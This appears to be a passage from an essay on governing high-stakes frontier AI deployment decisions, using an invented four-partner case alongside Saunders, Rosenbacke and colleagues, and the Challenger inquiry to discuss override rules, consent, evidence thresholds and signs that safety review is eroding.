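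Stock exchanges stop trading when prices move past a level fixed in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues use this as an example of a decision people make while they are calm so that nobody has to make it in a panic. But they say that rules only move discretion elsewhere, because somebody still has to decide whether two warnings are independent and whether a test is complete. They want every override published with a name and a reason. Their paper draws on fifty older safeguards, from juries to quarantine, which they describe as principles rather than proof. Three of the four researchers also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

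Company policies already rely on what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, which set out how to respond when a model reaches a given capability. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends that organisations exchange such plans before a crisis, including how they turn a warning into a decision. Following this recommendation, East would tell the other three partners in advance what evidence would lead it to vote for a shorter review. They could then hold East to that statement, and East could show that it was not inventing a reason.

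### Who should decide, and who should consent

In his principles for an AGI race, Saunders says that people without a conflict of interest should, at a minimum, take part in high-risk decisions. He distrusts the judgement of anyone with great wealth or power at stake. He also distrusts the judgement of people who have spent years building a system and making it safe, because they find it hard to think critically about its dangers. Almost everybody in the invented case has one of these conflicts. The engineers want their work to succeed, and all four governments would gain power from a successful deployment. The partners could reduce the problem by giving seats on the review board to experts from countries outside the project and paying them from a fund that no partner controls.

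He also wants decision-makers to seek authority that is as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow. When a risk falls on the whole world, they should seek it from people in other countries too, and ideally from the public. He criticises the Manhattan Project for being kept secret from most of Congress. He thinks secrecy can justify a narrower group only when there is a specific threat based on current intelligence.

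The four partners could not consult the world in 41 days, but Saunders points out that people can discuss hypothetical situations in advance without revealing what is going on. Before any rival is close, legislatures and non-member countries could debate whether they would accept a 12.8% risk of catastrophe to stop a rival with a 30% chance of deploying. Agreement to a published rule is weaker than agreement to a particular deployment, but much stronger than any agreement an emergency vote could obtain. A reader objected that broad groups are often confused and settle for the lowest common denominator. Saunders accepted that he had been too idealistic, but still thought decision-makers should at least try to include more people.

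Another reader criticized Saunders's requirement that benefits exceed risks about tenfold, because it would stop a US project with an 8% risk of AI takeover even if the alternative were a reckless Chinese project with a 50% risk. Saunders replied that he no longer endorses a tenfold margin for percentage points of existential risk, and suggested requiring something like 95% confidence that a decision does more good than harm, allowing for one's own bias. In the invented case, shortening the review helps only if the warning is true. Three independent warnings would raise the chance of that to 91% and four to 98%, so the 95% standard would require four. A minimum rule with that requirement would be almost the same as the absolute rule, since partners would rarely get four warnings in time.

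Saunders also wants anyone in a race to write down the conditions under which they would leave it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, comes close to this when he writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. The partners could be more specific by having a motion to shorten the review lapse after 30 days, or as soon as one of the two warnings behind it proved unfounded. The full review would then resume.

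### Signs that a rule is failing

A charter can keep the same wording for years while the partners stop following it. Some signs of this are visible long before an emergency.

Repeated false warnings are one sign of bias, although the partners should expect some. With the error rates used earlier, two warnings in three are false, so five in a row would be false about 13% of the time. If the people who raise the warnings want the project to move faster, and only one in six of their warnings is true, the chance is about 40%, or three times as high. After five false warnings in a row, the partners should investigate who produced them before accepting a sixth.

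A change of reviewers soon after an unwelcome verdict is more worrying. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose asking who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. Saunders reports that many, perhaps all, of the people at OpenAI who argued against releasing models at the highest risk level later left the company. Agreements that departing staff signed at the time could have stopped a dismissed safety adviser from speaking publicly, though OpenAI has since taken steps to undo them.

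Safety offices can also decline without anyone replacing their staff. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA's safety programme was extensive during the Moon landings but had become ineffective by 1986. The shuttle programme's manager described five failures of communication or organisation that affected the Challenger launch. The commission traced four of them to faults in the safety programme.

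Partners may also redefine the minimum tests until the model passes. Feynman noticed that NASA's criteria for certifying shuttles for flight often became gradually less strict. The agency knew the booster joints were faulty but came to treat the fault as an acceptable risk, and the Presidential Commission found that NASA played down the problem in briefings to management. After a seal failed in 1985, NASA restricted later launches, but according to the commission, the booster project's manager regularly waived the restriction. The partners should count waivers and publish every change to the list of tests. A change made while a model is under review should apply only to the next model.

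Unread verdicts are harder to spot, because a delegate can sign one without reading it. The partners could require each delegate to write down, before voting, the most serious problem the reviewers found and why it should or should not stop the deployment. If a delegate cannot do this, the vote should wait. The partners should also record how often a reviewer's objection changes a decision, which Rosenbacke and colleagues consider more informative than how often projects are stopped. If years pass without a change, either the developers have been very careful or the delegates are ignoring the reviewers. An outside panel could find out which by rereading a few old verdicts and asking the delegates who voted what they remember.
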